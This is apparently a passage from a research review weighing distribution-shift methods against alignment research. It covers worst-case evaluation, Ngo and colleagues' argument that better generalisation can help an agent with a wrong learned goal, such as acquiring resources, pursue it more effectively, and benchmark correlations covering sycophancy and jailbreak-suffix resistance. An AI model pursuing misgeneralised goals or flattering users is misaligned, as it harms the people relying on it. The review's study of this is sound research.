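Researchers still have good reasons to study average performance. Much of the recorded harm from deployed systems comes from common errors, such as the sepsis cases that Epic's first model missed. Researchers can measure such errors, compare methods on them and check whether a change has helped. They have much less to measure when the requirement is that a system never do anything catastrophic.

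Shift research already has a way to express the worst case. Group DRO belongs to a wider family of methods, distributionally robust optimisation, which Liu and colleagues describe as minimising

the largest value of R_q(f) over all distributions q in a set Q,

where R_q(f) is the average loss of model f on data from q. If Q includes a distribution made up entirely of the dangerous situation, the method will give that situation full weight however rare it is in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get a similar effect by giving hazards their own requirement. In both cases somebody has to think of the situation first, and be able to reproduce it without causing the harm.

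Alignment researchers do not consistently study the worst case either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Six of them are about human feedback or the internal workings of networks, and none of those six evaluated the worst case. One person coded this very small sample, so it cannot give a reliable rate, but it suggests that concern about catastrophes has not yet changed the way many alignment researchers test their methods.

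### When better generalisation makes things worse

Shift research mostly treats failure as a loss of accuracy, so better generalisation is always an improvement. Ngo and colleagues argue that this can be wrong for an agent. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the outcome of each action, and a learned reward model, which scores those outcomes. Improving the transition model in unfamiliar conditions should make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also pursue the wrong outcome more effectively. They conclude that measures which usually improve generalisation may be "ineffective or harmful" in such cases.

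Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how often the goal is wrong and how much harm a wrong goal does. Suppose 70% of agents have learned the intended goal and 30% a wrong one, and both groups achieve their goal in 40% of unfamiliar situations. A new method raises this to 90% for both.

| | Intended goal achieved | Wrong goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 28% | 12% |
| Skills improve | 63% | 27% |
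| Skills improve, and the share of agents with a wrong goal falls to 10% | 81% | 9% |

In the second row, the method raises intended outcomes by 35 percentage points and wrong ones by 15. It is worth using only if the harm from a wrong outcome is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of an intended one. That may be true in a game but not for an agent with access to a company's servers. In the third row, the method also corrects some of the goals, and wrong outcomes become rarer than they were at the start.

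A shift researcher can therefore answer that the reward model is itself a predictor, and that methods for handling distribution shift could improve it too. Ngo and colleagues partly support this. They list spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment as one cause of misaligned goals, and they expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these correlations. But they expect some to remain. For example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training might keep reinforcing that as a goal.

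*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) doubts that the distinction between skills and goals is useful in practice. It lists the distinction among several "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research, because common measures of alignment rise with general capability. But those measures are ratings of chatbot conversations, which do not test whether a model has learned the wrong goal. The paper accepts that current alignment benchmarks would miss dangerous cases that persist as models improve, so its result is better evidence against the benchmarks than against the distinction.

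### Correct labels and disputed intentions

The standard definition of distribution shift assumes a label Y that is right or wrong. For example, whether a photograph shows a cow does not depend on anyone's preferences. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua contrast detecting a cow with driving safely and comfortably, which nobody knows how to express fully as a loss function. Copying human drivers does not solve the problem, because many people roll through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. Mathematics is an exception, because a reliable proof checker can test for exactly the result people want.

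People may also disagree about what they want. Ji and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment* that people who rate answers have different cultural backgrounds, that some may deliberately introduce bias, and that a single reward model may not represent a diverse society. Ngo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining alignment in terms of widespread preferences, but this doesn't help when preferences are divided.

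A statistician could represent disagreement among raters with P(Y | X), since Y can be random, but rater error can produce the same probabilities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model represents this accurately by giving the blunt answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if everyone preferred the blunt answer and 40% of raters had pressed the wrong button. If the split comes from error, the developer should always provide the blunt answer, but if it comes from disagreement, doing so would displease 40% of users. A language model trained on these scores without a penalty would always give the blunt answer in either case.

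Recording who gave each rating would reveal the disagreement, but an invariance method might not use that information well. If we treat each group of raters as an environment, bluntness predicts approval in one and disapproval in the other, so the method would discard it for failing the invariance condition. Ignoring tone may be a reasonable compromise. But if one group approved of racist answers and the other did not, the same method could discard racism as an unstable feature. We can use the method to find where raters disagree, but someone still has to decide which disagreements the system should respect.

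### Safety research or capability research

The last disagreement is over whether making models robust is safety work or just part of making them better. Ren and colleagues tried to answer this with data. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as the capability score.

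They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation measures how similarly the two rank the models. A value of 100% means the same order, zero means no consistent relation and −100% means the reverse order. They set up the scoring on every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
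|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Correct labels for unusually hard natural photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resistance to an optimised suffix that defeats refusals | −28.4% |
| PGD | Correct labels after small, deliberately harmful changes to images | −41.8% |
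| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general ability. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little else. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could "safetywash" by presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will remain as models improve.

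ImageNet-A is the closest of these tests to distribution shift research, and scores on it correlate almost perfectly with capability. This resembles "accuracy on the line", which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to benchmarks in which spurious features remain useful. The high correlation may therefore mean that ImageNet-A is a poor test of robustness, not that robustness and capability are the same. Scores on the PGD test, which also measures robustness on ImageNet photographs, correlate negatively with capability.

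The choice of metric can also change the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 85% confident and right 95% of the time is less well calibrated but scores 0.06. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model.

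Plaut agrees that better generalisation improves both safety and capability, and he doubts that anyone can separate the two completely. People want agents to do useful things as well as avoid harm. But he argues that caution puts safety first, because a cautious agent acts only when a harmful error is unlikely. The prompt that let language model agents quit fits his argument, since it raised their safety score and slightly lowered their helpfulness. His argument applies better to asking for help and quitting than to Group DRO or broader training data, which aim mainly at accuracy.

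The underlying difference is over what counts as "safety research". Ren and colleagues reserve the term for work that improves safety beyond what greater capability would bring anyway. This rule is sensible for deciding which long-term problems to fund, but it doesn't help a hospital whose current sepsis model is unreliable, even if a future model will probably make fewer errors. Greater capability can also create risk, as the WMDP result suggests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* makes the same point with GPT-5, which writes more coherently than GPT-2 but could be judged less safe because it could help someone design a weapon.

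Later evidence makes any single correlation harder to trust. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of agent behaviour. Its standard score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. On the first nine models, the correlation for specificity was 0.85, so a study of a few models could have reached the opposite conclusion. The standard score is also seriously flawed, because a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 real models.

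*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that capability benchmarks with the same label tend to rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label do not. A safety benchmark that correlates weakly with capability may therefore measure something distinct about safety, or nothing consistent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

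### How separate the communities are

These disagreements might persist partly because the people involved rarely work together, but the available counts mostly measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords from those two fields, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The divide is less sharp than that figure alone would make it seem, because 51% of these authors had published work containing keywords from both fields.

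Roytburg and Miller measure the separation between safety and ethics, not between alignment and distribution shift research. They list distribution shift among the traditional concerns of safety, so a paper by a robustness researcher and an alignment researcher would probably count as a collaboration within safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also compare safety with ethics. They class 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the tensions between safety and ethics. Their lowest engagement score goes to papers that never mention the other field, and many of those may have had no reason to mention it.

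*Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closer to the relevant divide by sorting safety papers into subfields. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Safety research has moved towards practical work on models, some of which resembles the study of distribution shift. But the count combines robustness with three other subjects, and it does not show who wrote the papers. A direct measure would count how often researchers who work on shift and researchers who work on alignment write together or cite each other.
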